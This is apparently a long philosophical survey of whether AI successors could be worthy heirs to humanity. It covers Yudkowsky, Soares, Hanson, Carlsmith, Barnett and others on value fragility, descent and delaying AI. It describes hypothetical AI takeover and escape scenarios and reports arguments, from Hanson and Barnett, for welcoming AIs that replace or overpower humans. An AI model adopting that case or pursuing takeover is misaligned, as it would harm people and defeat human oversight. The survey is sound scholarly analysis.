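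Ord's wording differs from Yudkowsky's test in two ways. First, Ord asks for moral agency, which a being might have without sharing our values. The drifted uploads would qualify if they still listened to moral arguments, however odd their conclusions, but a paperclip-maker that no argument could move would not. Second, he requires that we give rise to the new agents, which is a form of descent. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* therefore asks about moral agents who do not descend from us. It considers defining existential risk as a threat to the potential for value anywhere in the universe, but concludes that this would not quite work either. One obvious difficulty is that if kind aliens were going to fill the galaxies anyway, the loss of humanity might hardly count.

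### Whether AIs could be worthy heirs

People who want to control what AIs value are often accused of mere prejudice in favour of their own species. Arbital's *Cosmopolitan value* describes the attitude behind this suspicion. Cosmopolitans accept in advance that other beings may have valuable lives, even when we don't find them easy to understand. To a cosmopolitan, someone who refuses to let AIs find their own path seems not to have learned this. Arbital reports that some alignment theorists protest, "We are cosmopolitans!"

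Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to clear up the misunderstanding in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He distinguishes narrow human desires, such as his own liking for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and wanting alien minds to enjoy whatever aliens enjoy. He doesn't mind whether AIs like vanilla, but he wants them to have the broad desires, and he thinks his opponents assume they will.

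But even a broad desire is a human one, and other minds may not share it. We may wish an ant queen well without her caring about us. Soares writes that the cosmopolitan dream is "written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars", so someone must work out how to put it into an AI. He would be delighted with AIs that cared about all sentient beings, but he did not think we were on track to build them.

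Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares had not understood the people he was arguing with, and summarized their position. They think humans and AIs will probably want different things, and that humans would prefer to get their way. But they don't think we should build a permanent slave society to ensure that we do, since we wouldn't want that if our positions were reversed. They also argue that we have benefited from earlier changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have liked to prevent. In their view, respecting what AIs want seems foolish when the example is a future full of paperclips because that example assumes the AIs will want something sterile.

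Paperclips are easy to despise, so Soares needs to show that real AIs would want something similarly empty. By design, the essay states his position without arguing for it at length.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that they do care, and that humanity should build superintelligence one day. They like the idea of new minds that surpass us, and of machines that we could think of as our children. They call a future locked into the values of twenty-first-century humans "outright dystopian". They think AIs could be worthy heirs, but not the ones that companies would produce by racing ahead now.

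One reason they give is that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing conscious beings. Another is that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, so an AI with a large enough lead could prevent any other civilisation from existing. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society may have to restrain the intolerant. Similarly, people who want a future with many kinds of mind cannot give absolute power to a mind that wants only one kind.

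The supplement includes a parable by Soares for readers who hope that a complicated AI would at least do complicated things. A machine escapes, burns the Earth for fuel and builds galaxy after galaxy of puppet shows. No two puppets say the same thing, so the result is technically complex, but the machine feels nothing and there is no audience.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to killing everyone who stands in the way of a better future, which they call "supervillain behavior". They consider the killing a tragedy regardless of what the successors go on to do. Kraus (2025), reviewing their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky was already expressing little hope by 2022. In a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

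### Whose values count

People disagree about nearly everything, so a successor that carries "our" values has to carry the values of some people in particular. Soares sometimes writes as though "we" were all cosmopolitans, but clearly not everyone is.

In CEV, Yudkowsky proposes including everyone alive. He thinks programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To support this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist American in the same position to do. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. Their best advice would be to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would think if he were wiser, and include the whole world, because he would never agree to include only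 Muslims. They then realise that they should follow the same advice themselves, as Yudkowsky tries to do.

For the same reason, Yudkowsky won't give extra weight to people who are wise and kind. The programmers would have to decide who those people were, which he regards as "taking over the world by proxy". He also doesn't want to write a list of rights into the AI at the start, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong.

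This fair starting point doesn't guarantee a fair result. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people would care about being nice. The other 80% might then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He concedes that CEV does not rule this out. Animals would have no vote unless humanity decided to give them one, and Yudkowsky writes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

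The argument that value is fragile makes the disagreement look worse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", notices a momentum in the debate about AI risk towards regarding more and more agents as misaligned, including other humans. If leaving one thing out of an AI's values could ruin the future, then differences between people might matter a great deal too, since even neighbours who get on well might want very different things done with a galaxy.

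Yudkowsky hopes that many of these differences would shrink. Some rest on factual mistakes, which knowledge would correct. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. If the remaining differences are still too large, the AI should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in particular, and stop. The value criterion would then be less useful, but it could still rule out some outcomes. Nearly everyone would reject a universe of paperclips, even if they could never agree on the best alternative.

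### Whether wiser people would choose to be replaced

CEV could also work against the people it starts from, because if they thought for long enough, they might decide that something else should take their place. Yudkowsky mentions "everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not" among the developments that might shock us. In a gentler version, people might come to think it cruel to have an ordinary child when they could have an enhanced one who would suffer less, and after a few generations no ordinary humans would be left.

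Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where Soares published his essay, expects his own values to move somewhat in this direction. He wrote in the comments that after enough reflection he would probably give no special consideration to the minds that happened to be alive in 2022, compared with other possible minds that seemed "cooler". Christiano disagreed. He did not believe that people who had time to reflect would "stamp out 99% of their kindness to existing agents", and thought most people would be sceptical of such a strong claim about human nature. Neither could point to much evidence, because they were disagreeing about what humans would conclude under conditions nobody has ever been in.

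Defenders of alignment also reply that an aligned AI has to decide what to do next in a world where billions of people already have lives, families and plans, and nearly all of them want to go on living. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) counts those wishes from the beginning. An AI choosing the best possible contents for an empty universe might well choose something other than us, but an aligned AI does not face that choice. People might also prefer to explore the universe for themselves, in which case an AI that shared their values would leave them plenty to do.

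The reply has some force, but starting from a world with humans in it can't by itself protect them. A builder who buys a plot with a cottage on it may still knock the cottage down. The cottage is safe only if the builder cares about that particular cottage or the people living in it. Similarly, humans are safe under CEV only if reflective people would still care about those who already exist, and Habryka and Christiano disagree about whether they would.

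As a further protection, Yudkowsky would let the programmers switch off a running CEV before they set it irrevocably in motion, but not tinker with it to get the result they prefer. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He also admits that he would refuse to help with some things even if everyone wanted them.

An off switch is a good defence against a future people would hate, but it is less clear why anyone should use it to prevent one they would freely choose. Suppose everybody lives as long as they like, but over the centuries they all decide to raise digital children instead of human ones. The AI started from a world with people in it and gave them what they wanted, and their children hold their values. These children are humanity's heirs by Yudkowsky's test, so anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong must care about more than whether our values survive.

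## Hanson's claim that AIs are our descendants whatever they value

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks that future AIs will be our descendants and that we should treat them much as parents treat children who have grown up strange. He sees descent as a reason to let machines inherit the future, though people who care about descent as well as values usually see it as a reason not to. He regards most fear of what AIs will want as an older generation's dislike of a younger one.

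### An old complaint about the young

Hanson made an early version of the argument in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the dangers of AI. He begins with three trends. Humans have grown steadily more powerful. The growth has sped up, with large jumps when primates became human, humans took up farming, and farmers turned to industry. Values have changed too, and they changed faster when power grew faster. Since people live at least as long as they used to, each of them now sees more change in a lifetime. The old have to share the world with younger people who are more powerful and whose values they dislike.

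Hanson then takes a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon warn that a superior AI may destroy what we value unless someone programs it not to, and replaces the references to AI with "descendant". The new version sounds like a grandparent worrying about the young, and he thinks it loses nothing important. He thinks it hardly matters whether our descendants are "machines or biological meat", because either could be stronger than us and want different things. He adds that parents have always responded by trying to pass on their values, "with modest success".

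Muehlhauser and Salamon hoped to build AIs whose goals the designers could set precisely, and to slow the world down until somebody knew how. Hanson calls people who want this "value totalitarians", because they would control everything that shapes values. He doubts the plan would work and dislikes the concentration of power it would need, though he admits it is worth considering.

A reply posted with the comment points out that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but we would not let either find its own way in life. So Hanson has to show that AIs resemble children in the ways that matter. The reply also rejects the charge of brainwashing, because engineers who can build either a friendly or an unfriendly AI shape a mind whichever they choose, and the unfriendly one isn't freer just because it is easier to build.

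### Rivals and descendants

In later essays, Hanson explains why we should side with our descendants. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), a collection of short pieces by him, David Brin, Mike Godwin and others for the magazine Reason, he describes two attitudes that evolution has given us. We feel rivalry towards creatures who live alongside us and compete with us for mates, allies or resources. We distrust them because they carry different genes, and we distrust them more the stranger they are. We feel nurture towards our descendants, and we indulge them even when they grow stronger than us and win their conflicts with us. Hanson argues that AIs more capable than humans don't exist yet and will come from us when they do, so they are our descendants, and he concludes, "Let us indulge them."

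Hanson's claim requires AIs to carry our genes, but they have no DNA. In his Quillette essay, he therefore defines "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. By that definition, he thinks, most human genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years, a view close to Moravec's idea of cultural heredity. Developers are now giving AIs our tendencies towards "awe, laughter, love, friendship" and much else, and AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass these on. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants", and that an instinct to fight them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

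On this account, each generation of AIs only has to inherit something from the one before. Shared values help make the first AIs our descendants, but later generations can lose those values. An AI a thousand generations from now could care nothing for laughter or friendship and still descend from us, just as we descend from fish. An AI that wanted only paperclips from the day it was switched on would less clearly be our descendant, because it would have inherited so little, but Hanson predicts that the first AIs will not be like that.

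Hanson compares this to a ban on leaving Earth. Someone might want such a ban because space is so much bigger that the people living there would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. Once there are people in space, those on Earth might sensibly take their own side. But Hanson thinks it makes no sense to take sides now, when the people who will live in both places are all our descendants. He sees AIs as descendants too, who will spread into a larger space of possible minds.

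Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. With AI, that exception applies to nearly everyone, because our descendants might move to Mars but can't become machine minds unless uploading works. The analogy also supports neutrality only until the other side exists.

### Genes, memes and gut bacteria

Tim Tyler, who writes about cultural evolution, argues in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. We inherit genes in the ordinary sense, which are stretches of DNA, and memes, which are pieces of culture that people copy from one another, such as tunes, recipes and beliefs. Each of us carries many lineages of both kinds, and some can survive without the others. If machines replaced us, our memes might flourish while our DNA died out. Tyler therefore sees no evolutionary mistake in people's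 objections to being replaced, which he regards as one lineage's response to competition from another. He adds that Hanson's definition would count the gut bacteria we excrete as our descendants.

Tyler is right about where parental feeling comes from. An instinct to protect children spread because the children carried copies of their parents' DNA, and AIs carry none. But the instinct responds to things like a small face, a cry, or months of feeding and carrying, rather than to DNA itself, which is partly why people can love adopted children and even dogs. A chatbot with a sweet voice might trigger it too, but a program that schedules container ships probably wouldn't, however much human knowledge had gone into it. So the feeling would not follow cultural descent either.

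Hanson could answer that people also make sacrifices for a religion, a craft or a nation, and so must care about their cultural heirs. But people who care about their cultural heirs usually care what those heirs believe and do. An old priest who trains a successor wants him to keep the faith. If the successor uses what he learned about public speaking and fundraising to open a casino, the priest probably won't be comforted by having a cultural descendant. Concern for cultural heirs tends to depend on the values they keep, whereas Hanson was supposed to give us a reason to care about AIs whatever they value.

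### Why please evolution?

Even if Hanson were right about what evolution favours, it is unclear why anyone should go along with it. He writes that natural selection "just does not approve" of putting your own generation first. But selection is only a process by which some traits become more common than others. Judged by how many descendants he leaves, a man who uses contraception is making a mistake and ought to donate sperm regularly, but very few men see this as a reason to do so.

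A more promising argument starts from *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, where Hanson observes that our values come from our culture, genes and experience, and are detailed enough for the choices we typically face. But he thinks most of us would hardly know what to do with a choice picked at random from all the possible ones, and would react to its surface features. A choice about the fate of machine civilisations in a million years may be of that kind. If our feelings about it are close to random, we might reasonably ask what those feelings evolved to do.

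That might persuade someone with no firm view about the distant future. It is less persuasive about the near future, because people know, without imagining all possible worlds, that they want their families to live.

Parenthood can also support a more modest conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if we made AIs who were like us in every morally relevant way, we would probably owe them more than we owe human strangers, as parents owe more to their own children. But we could owe them more without owing them our place in the world, just as parents can owe a child food, affection and an education without owing her the house they still live in.

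### Strange grandchildren and murderous ones

Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's case in "Does AI risk 'other' the AIs?" (2024), part of his series on otherness and control. To "other" someone is to treat them as an outsider because they are different. Carlsmith reconstructs the charge as follows:

1. People worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
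2. Neither belief is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Hanson expects AIs to be fairly like us, because companies will design them to fill jobs humans used to do, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for either point. A system can do a human job without having human values, and laws that protect humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the power needed to enforce them.

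He also separates having unusual values from wanting to kill people. If your neighbour Bob likes murder and you don't, his values certainly differ from yours, but you aren't a bigot for keeping him away from your babies. Families make the same distinction. A grandmother may be dismayed when her grandson becomes a monk and gives away the family silver, but she can still love him and accept that he has his own life to lead. If he poisons her to get the house, nobody expects her family to accept the murder as a generational difference in values.

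Hanson knows these are separate issues. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he considers an AI revolution in which the machines free themselves but take nothing else. AIs would be so easy to copy that their wages would stay near subsistence, so humans would lose little by no longer owning them. Humans could live well on their other assets, but only if the AIs left those alone. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he writes that older minds might hope to retire peacefully on their investments, but that this is "far from assured" if culture changes fast enough. He means the warning to apply to human descendants as well as AIs.

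One reader of Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by pointing out that AIs may never unite against us. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. Another reader replies that if none of the AIs cared about us, we might fare much the same whether they united or not.

James Hughes, a transhumanist who has argued for decades that moral concern should extend beyond humans, also rejects Hanson's kind of indulgence toward AIs. Hughes (2026) argues in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* that letting new members into the moral community doesn't mean letting them murder or subjugate the existing ones. He is relaxed about enhanced humans, since a woman with an implant for dementia "is still someone's daughter". He wants a cautious "immigration policy" for machine minds, under which they would gain legal status as they earned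 our trust.

### A farmer from 1700

Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about future humans more seriously. They may be much stranger than Hanson's opponents expect, even if AIs turn out stranger than Hanson expects.

A farmer in an English village in 1700 might believe that God set the squire above him, and him above his wife and children. He might want his son to obey him and keep the land, his daughter to marry a man the family approves of, and everyone to be in church on Sunday. About twelve generations later, his descendant might be a divorced software designer in Leeds who has never been to church, argues with her boss and sees her father at Christmas.

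According to Hanson, humanity's values have changed without anyone having to argue for the change. In the game designer Frank Lantz's paraphrase of a conversation about AI between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson describes how foragers became farmers and took on "farmer values". As people grew rich, the pressures behind those values eased, and people partly returned to the ways of foragers. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson calls us "hyper-farmers at work", where we accept hierarchy and obedience, and foragers at home, where we prefer travel, art and promiscuity.

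On the simplest reading of the value criterion, the designer is not the farmer's successor, because she doesn't care about the same things. On the looser reading she may be, since both love their children and hate to see them suffer. On the loosest reading, the answer depends on how the family's values changed. Giving up slavery might count as extending the farmer's values, because the case against it involved a lot of argument, but drifting away from church because the shops had started opening on Sundays would not.

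How bad the farmer would find her world also depends on how his values combine. Suppose he gives his own village 9 for piety, 8 for family duty and 2 for comfort, and gives her world 1, 5 and 10. If he adds the scores, the village gets 19 and her world 16. If he multiplies them, the village gets 144 and her world 50, and a zero for piety would make her world worthless to him however comfortable she is. Yudkowsky's claim about fragility holds only if some values combine in this second way.

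Few people today wish that the farmer had been able to stop all this. Hanson similarly asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone will be glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered.

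The better test is whether the farmer himself would be glad after thinking it over, and he might be. Carlsmith suggests that Aristotle, who defended slavery, could have come to see why it was wrong. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that the average ancient Greek would recover from the shock and see a lot of good in our world. Econlib's (2016) review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* also says that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. The farmer may well have buried several of his children, so he might forgive much about a world where few parents have to.

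This defence doesn't help Hanson, who denies that reasoning has had much to do with the change. Suppose Hanson is right, and the farmer would still be horrified however long he thought about it. Then if we leave our descendants' values alone, we should expect them to horrify us too, even once we fully understand them, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

We might also live to see such a change in values, unlike the farmer, who died long before his family stopped going to church. Hanson expects economic and technological change to become more than fifty times faster over the next century or so, and thinks cultures change at roughly the same rate as economies. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so ten doublings take about 150 years. At fifty times the speed, they would take about three years.

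### If small differences ruin everything

Hanson thinks the usual argument against AI applies just as well to our human descendants. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their book that training an AI tells you little about what it will want once it is far more powerful. Hanson objects that human descendants will also change through selection and training, so the same reasoning should make us expect them to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker. Some people have told him that AIs will change faster, but he doesn't see why speed by the clock should matter if the AIs also live faster.

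A defender of the value criterion can accept part of this. A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that value drift would remain a problem even if we solved alignment, and thinks that overlooking it is like overlooking ageing. Perhaps we should worry about both value drift and misalignment. But most people don't believe that their great-grandchildren will make the future worthless, so they need to explain why the argument applies to AIs and not to their great-grandchildren.

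In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith shows how difficult that is. The best general argument he knows for thinking that value is fragile is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree closely in everyday life and still disagree completely about the best possible universe. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who only wants as little suffering as possible would both give aspirin to a person with a headache. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

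The same argument applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content to repeat the best experience forever or to live in a simulation. If they still held those views after reflection, they would be no better than paperclip-makers by Yudkowsky's standard. Humans have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, so their values may converge when they reflect, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. On the strictest version of the test, people could trust only themselves, and only until an experience such as reading a good book or falling in love changed their values.

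Few people will accept that, so some part of the argument is probably wrong. Perhaps value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. Carlsmith cites Grace's observation that a face without a nose doesn't look like a normal face, yet programs trained to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Leaving boredom out of an AI, as in Yudkowsky's example, may likewise be a mistake that would ruin everything but that training rarely produces. This makes human descendants look safer, and some AIs too.

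Carlsmith himself shifts attention from values to power. He traces much of the trouble to imagining that one agent will take over and rearrange the universe to suit itself. In ordinary life, laws and rivals have limited what each generation could do to the others, so nobody had to make their grandchildren's values exactly right. One commenter notes that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, and he doubts that it is.

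But AIs might become so powerful that these limits no longer hold. Having many AIs would not help much if some wanted staples, others wanted drawing pins and none cared about people. Carlsmith concludes that those with good values need enough power to protect them, though not power over everything. So it may be reasonable to worry more about AIs than about grandchildren, even if both would fail a strict test of values, because the grandchildren are much less likely to hold all the power.

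### How much change Hanson would accept

In her conversation with Hanson, Grace asks whether he is "just fine with anything". As Lantz tells it, he replies by comparing two futures. In the "quiet" one, humanity controls its descendants so that they don't change much, never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. In the "loud" one, it spreads through a million galaxies with descendants who are very weird by our standards. Hanson chooses the loud future. When Grace suggests a delay to gain more control over future values, he says it probably wouldn't make much difference in the long run, and that descendants should be free to choose what they become.

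He also questions whether we know what we want to preserve. You might not mind if a favourite song disappeared as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared as long as there was music. You might even give up music for something else that was difficult and expressive. Hanson knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. She is fairly sure that she wouldn't like a world where nothing happened except a number going up in a ledger, though she can't say exactly what it would lack.

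When Grace asks about consciousness, Hanson suggests that customers will pay for AIs that have experiences, or at least seem to. Grace thinks people might prefer servants without any. Hanson calls her example of a paperclip-maker a "cartoonish extreme" that no evolutionary process would favour. He expects AIs to continue our quarrels over Plato and Aristotle, and to really care who is right. So he doesn't quite welcome successors whatever they value, because he has ruled out the ones that would be hardest to welcome. Someone less confident in ruling them out could accept his whole argument from descent and still want to know what the AIs will care about.

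More recently, Hanson has described some drift as a danger. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he argues that the world's dominant culture has too little variety and faces too little competition, so it is drifting into habits that won't last. He expects the population to start falling within a few decades and innovation to pause for a long time. Unless something changes, he expects small religious groups that have many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, to overtake everyone else within a few centuries. He thinks the remedy most likely to work, though still a long shot, is to create human-level digital minds in time and let them compete. He argues that their cultures would have to work well to survive, and would soon dominate the world.

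This is hard to reconcile with his advice to indulge our descendants. In a world of Amish farmers, the farmers would be humanity's descendants by both DNA and culture, and they would have changed in ways that modern people find strange. By Hanson's argument, we should be as ready to indulge them as we are to indulge the machines, but he hopes to stop them from replacing his culture.

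## Barnett's charge that the case for delaying AI is loyalty to a species

Hanson wants us to welcome AI successors because they descend from us. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, is similarly tolerant of them but doesn't rely on descent. He addresses effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can and often want to delay advanced AI until researchers can make it safe. Many of them accept something close to impartial welfarism, the view that only welfare matters and everyone's counts equally. In *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* (2025), Barnett argues that this view doesn't justify the delay they want. He suspects that the usual case for delay rests on speciesism, which gives a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species.

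### An asteroid and an AI takeover

The case Barnett attacks starts from Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", which argues that lowering the risk of extinction matters far more than speeding up progress. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisation could last a billion years. A ten-year delay would use up one hundred-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million. Supporters of delay add that AI might wipe us out, and that more time for research would make this less likely.

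Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid. A large enough one would kill everyone and leave nobody to build another civilisation. An AI takeover might also kill all humans, but the AIs would survive and could spread across the galaxies and live rich lives.

Suppose the future is worth H if humans stay in charge and A if AIs take over. Stopping an asteroid from wiping out humanity saves H, but stopping an AI takeover saves only H − A. If the AIs' lives would be as good and as numerous as ours, the difference is zero. Someone who counts all welfare equally therefore needs a reason to think that A is smaller than H. Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't provide one, because it leaves open which futures are desirable. Barnett allows that a good reason might exist, but says that effective altruists have rarely argued for one in print. He suspects that the most common case for delay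 depends largely on an unstated preference for the human species, though he doesn't claim that this case reflects what most effective altruists think.

The arithmetic supports Barnett only if H and A are almost exactly equal in expectation, or if we have no idea which is larger. Even if an AI civilisation were 99% as good as a human one, a delay that cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point would save a ten-thousandth of the future's value, which is 10,000 times what the delay would lose. So his argument needs more than the possibility that AIs would have a good future.

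### The people alive at the time

Barnett compares an AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations. Everyone who now runs a government, a company or a household will die, and people who don't yet exist will take their place. He coins the word "shumans" for the humans alive today. When the last shuman dies, this generation's particular values will be gone, yet nobody calls that an existential catastrophe. He doesn't find it obvious that being replaced by AIs would be much worse.

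One critic replied that, because of genes and culture, we share far more with the next generation than we are likely to share with AIs. They added that we have inherited obligations from the past and owe something to the people who come next, so we have no right to trade away those people's influence.

Barnett concedes that it would be a moral disaster if AI killed everyone alive. But he thinks concern for living people favours building AI quickly, because advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing. In the discussion of his essay, he supposes that AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, that a ten-year pause would halve it, and that AI-driven medicine would have saved everyone who dies in the meantime. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, about 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of the pause, to spare each person a 1% risk.

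On these assumptions, a pause is worthwhile for people now alive only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year. If medicine could prevent only half the deaths, 0.4 points would be enough. The critic Barnett was answering agreed with the general point if future lives count for nothing, but expected a pause to cut the risk by more than this.

The trade also depends on how much people gain from being rich. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, Jones finds that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth accepting. If extra income can't raise wellbeing past a certain ceiling, only small risks are acceptable. Longer lives also change the result, because they directly offset the risk of death.

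Living people may also want humanity to continue after they are gone. A commenter on the 2025 essay cited the film *Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have children and the world sinks into despair, although no one has to die early. The commenter compared us to a couple choosing between a baby and a robot. Neither would suffer from never existing, but the couple's wish for a baby is a reason to have one. On this view, extinction is bad because it would frustrate a wish that nearly everyone has, and we can count that wish without giving humans extra weight. Another commenter noted that this can't settle the matter alone, since whoever comes to exist will have wishes too.

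Barnett doubts the wish is very strong, because people spend most of their income on themselves and their families and save little for later generations. But as the first commenter replied, nobody expects their savings to affect whether humanity survives.

Barnett also imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia and dies peacefully, and sentient aliens then settle the Earth. In the other, everyone alive suffers for two hellish years and dies painfully, and a new set of humans follows. He expects most people to choose the first, and they probably would. But someone who cared a good deal about the species might choose it too, since choosing the second would mean giving up a hundred good years. A better test would give everyone alive the same pleasant century in both futures, to see whether people minded who came next.

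### Whether AIs would have good lives, or make them

Many people reply to Barnett that AIs may not be conscious, in which case an AI civilisation could be enormous and contain no welfare. Nate Soares expects roughly this if AI takes over. Barnett answers that anyone who relies on this should say so, because their case for delay might fail if AIs turned out to be conscious. He thinks they quite likely will be. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. This suggests that consciousness isn't a fluke of the human brain. But octopuses are still animals with nerve cells, so Barnett needs functionalism or something like it to extend the point to computers.

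Even conscious AIs might not care about filling the future with good lives, but Barnett replies that most humans don't either. When people deliberately create conscious creatures other than their own children, they usually do so for food. An aligned AI would help people do what they want, and *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* distinguishes this from acting ethically. An unaligned AI that had learned from human writing would probably pick up many of our moral ideas, and might take them more seriously than we do. It might also enjoy pursuing goals that seem pointless to us. Barnett sees no great moral difference between an AI's wish for a paperclip and a person's wish for a luxury wristwatch, if satisfying the wish feels good.

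Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this overlooks where most of the welfare would come from. Suppose 99% of resources go to ordinary consumption and 1% to deliberately creating the best possible lives. If the second use produces a thousand times as much welfare from the same resources, that 1% produces about ten times as much as everything else. The main question is then who is more likely to spend resources that way. Barnett didn't see why altruism should be so much more productive, since a selfish AI could give itself extremely intense happiness. Greenblatt thought selfish beings would create far fewer others to share it.

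Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, offered a toy model in the same discussion. Imagine a million possible sets of values, all compatible with human moral ideas. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including Shah's own. An aligned AI gives each of the 1,000 equal weight, so Shah's values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI also holds some number of values, S, but draws them at random from the million. The chance that Shah's are among them is S/1,000,000, and they get a weight of 1/S if they are, so their expected weight is

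(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000.

Shah therefore does a thousand times better with the aligned AI, and the same calculation works for utilitarianism if it replaces "Shah's values". The size of the gap depends on the assumption that an unaligned AI draws from the whole million. An AI trained on human writing might draw mostly from the humans' thousand, which would make the gap much smaller.

Another of Barnett's critics argued that we don't know exactly what we value, and that "the only pointer to our values that we have is ourselves". On this view, our values are like an unwritten family recipe. The only way to learn how much salt goes in is to watch the grandmother who makes the dish, and if she dies, a skilled stranger will probably make a different one.

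### Does the uncertainty cut both ways?

Barnett argues that an AI civilisation could be far worse than ours or far better, and that nobody has much evidence either way. He therefore thinks we should suspend judgement instead of treating delay as the safe default. A commenter argued that even a small reduction in the risk of a terrible future would justify a short wait. Barnett replied that waiting is also risky, because it might entrench human values worse than those AIs would have had. He also distrusts plans that rest on a 51% to 49% judgement, since the next argument could reverse it.

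Barnett is right that ignorance alone can't show that an AI civilisation would be less valuable than a human one. But we know more about humans than about future AIs. We know that humans are conscious and that some of them care about strangers, while for future AIs we have to guess. If there were a 70% chance that the AIs would feel anything, their civilisation would have to be about 1.4 times as good as ours in the cases where they did, to match ours in expected value. Barnett thinks that AIs could be more conscious than we are, but this is a further guess.

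One commenter expected AIs that took over violently to be among the less worthy successors. This seems right, since a machine that has killed eight billion people probably doesn't care much about welfare in general. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett suggests that unaligned AIs might well trade with us instead, to our benefit. If so, we have less to fear from them, but his comparison between human extinction and a new AI civilisation no longer applies.

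Waiting also has an advantage even if H and A are equal in expectation. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5. Handing over now is worth 1 on average, the same as never handing over. If people wait until they know which kind of AI they have, and hand over only to the better kind, the average is (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25.

Barnett rejects this argument when a commenter applies it to alignment. He says that preserving humanity's options is valuable only if we trust humanity to use them well, and that the people who die during the delay have no options left. Both points have some force. If humans would refuse to hand over even to the better AIs, waiting is worth only 1. But a takeover is much harder to reverse than a delay, so an impartial welfarist has a reason to wait that has nothing to do with species. How long to wait depends on whether we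 are learning anything from the research.

### Christiano's good successors

In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), Paul Christiano considers which AIs we should be glad to see take over. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be at least nine-tenths as good as an aligned AI.

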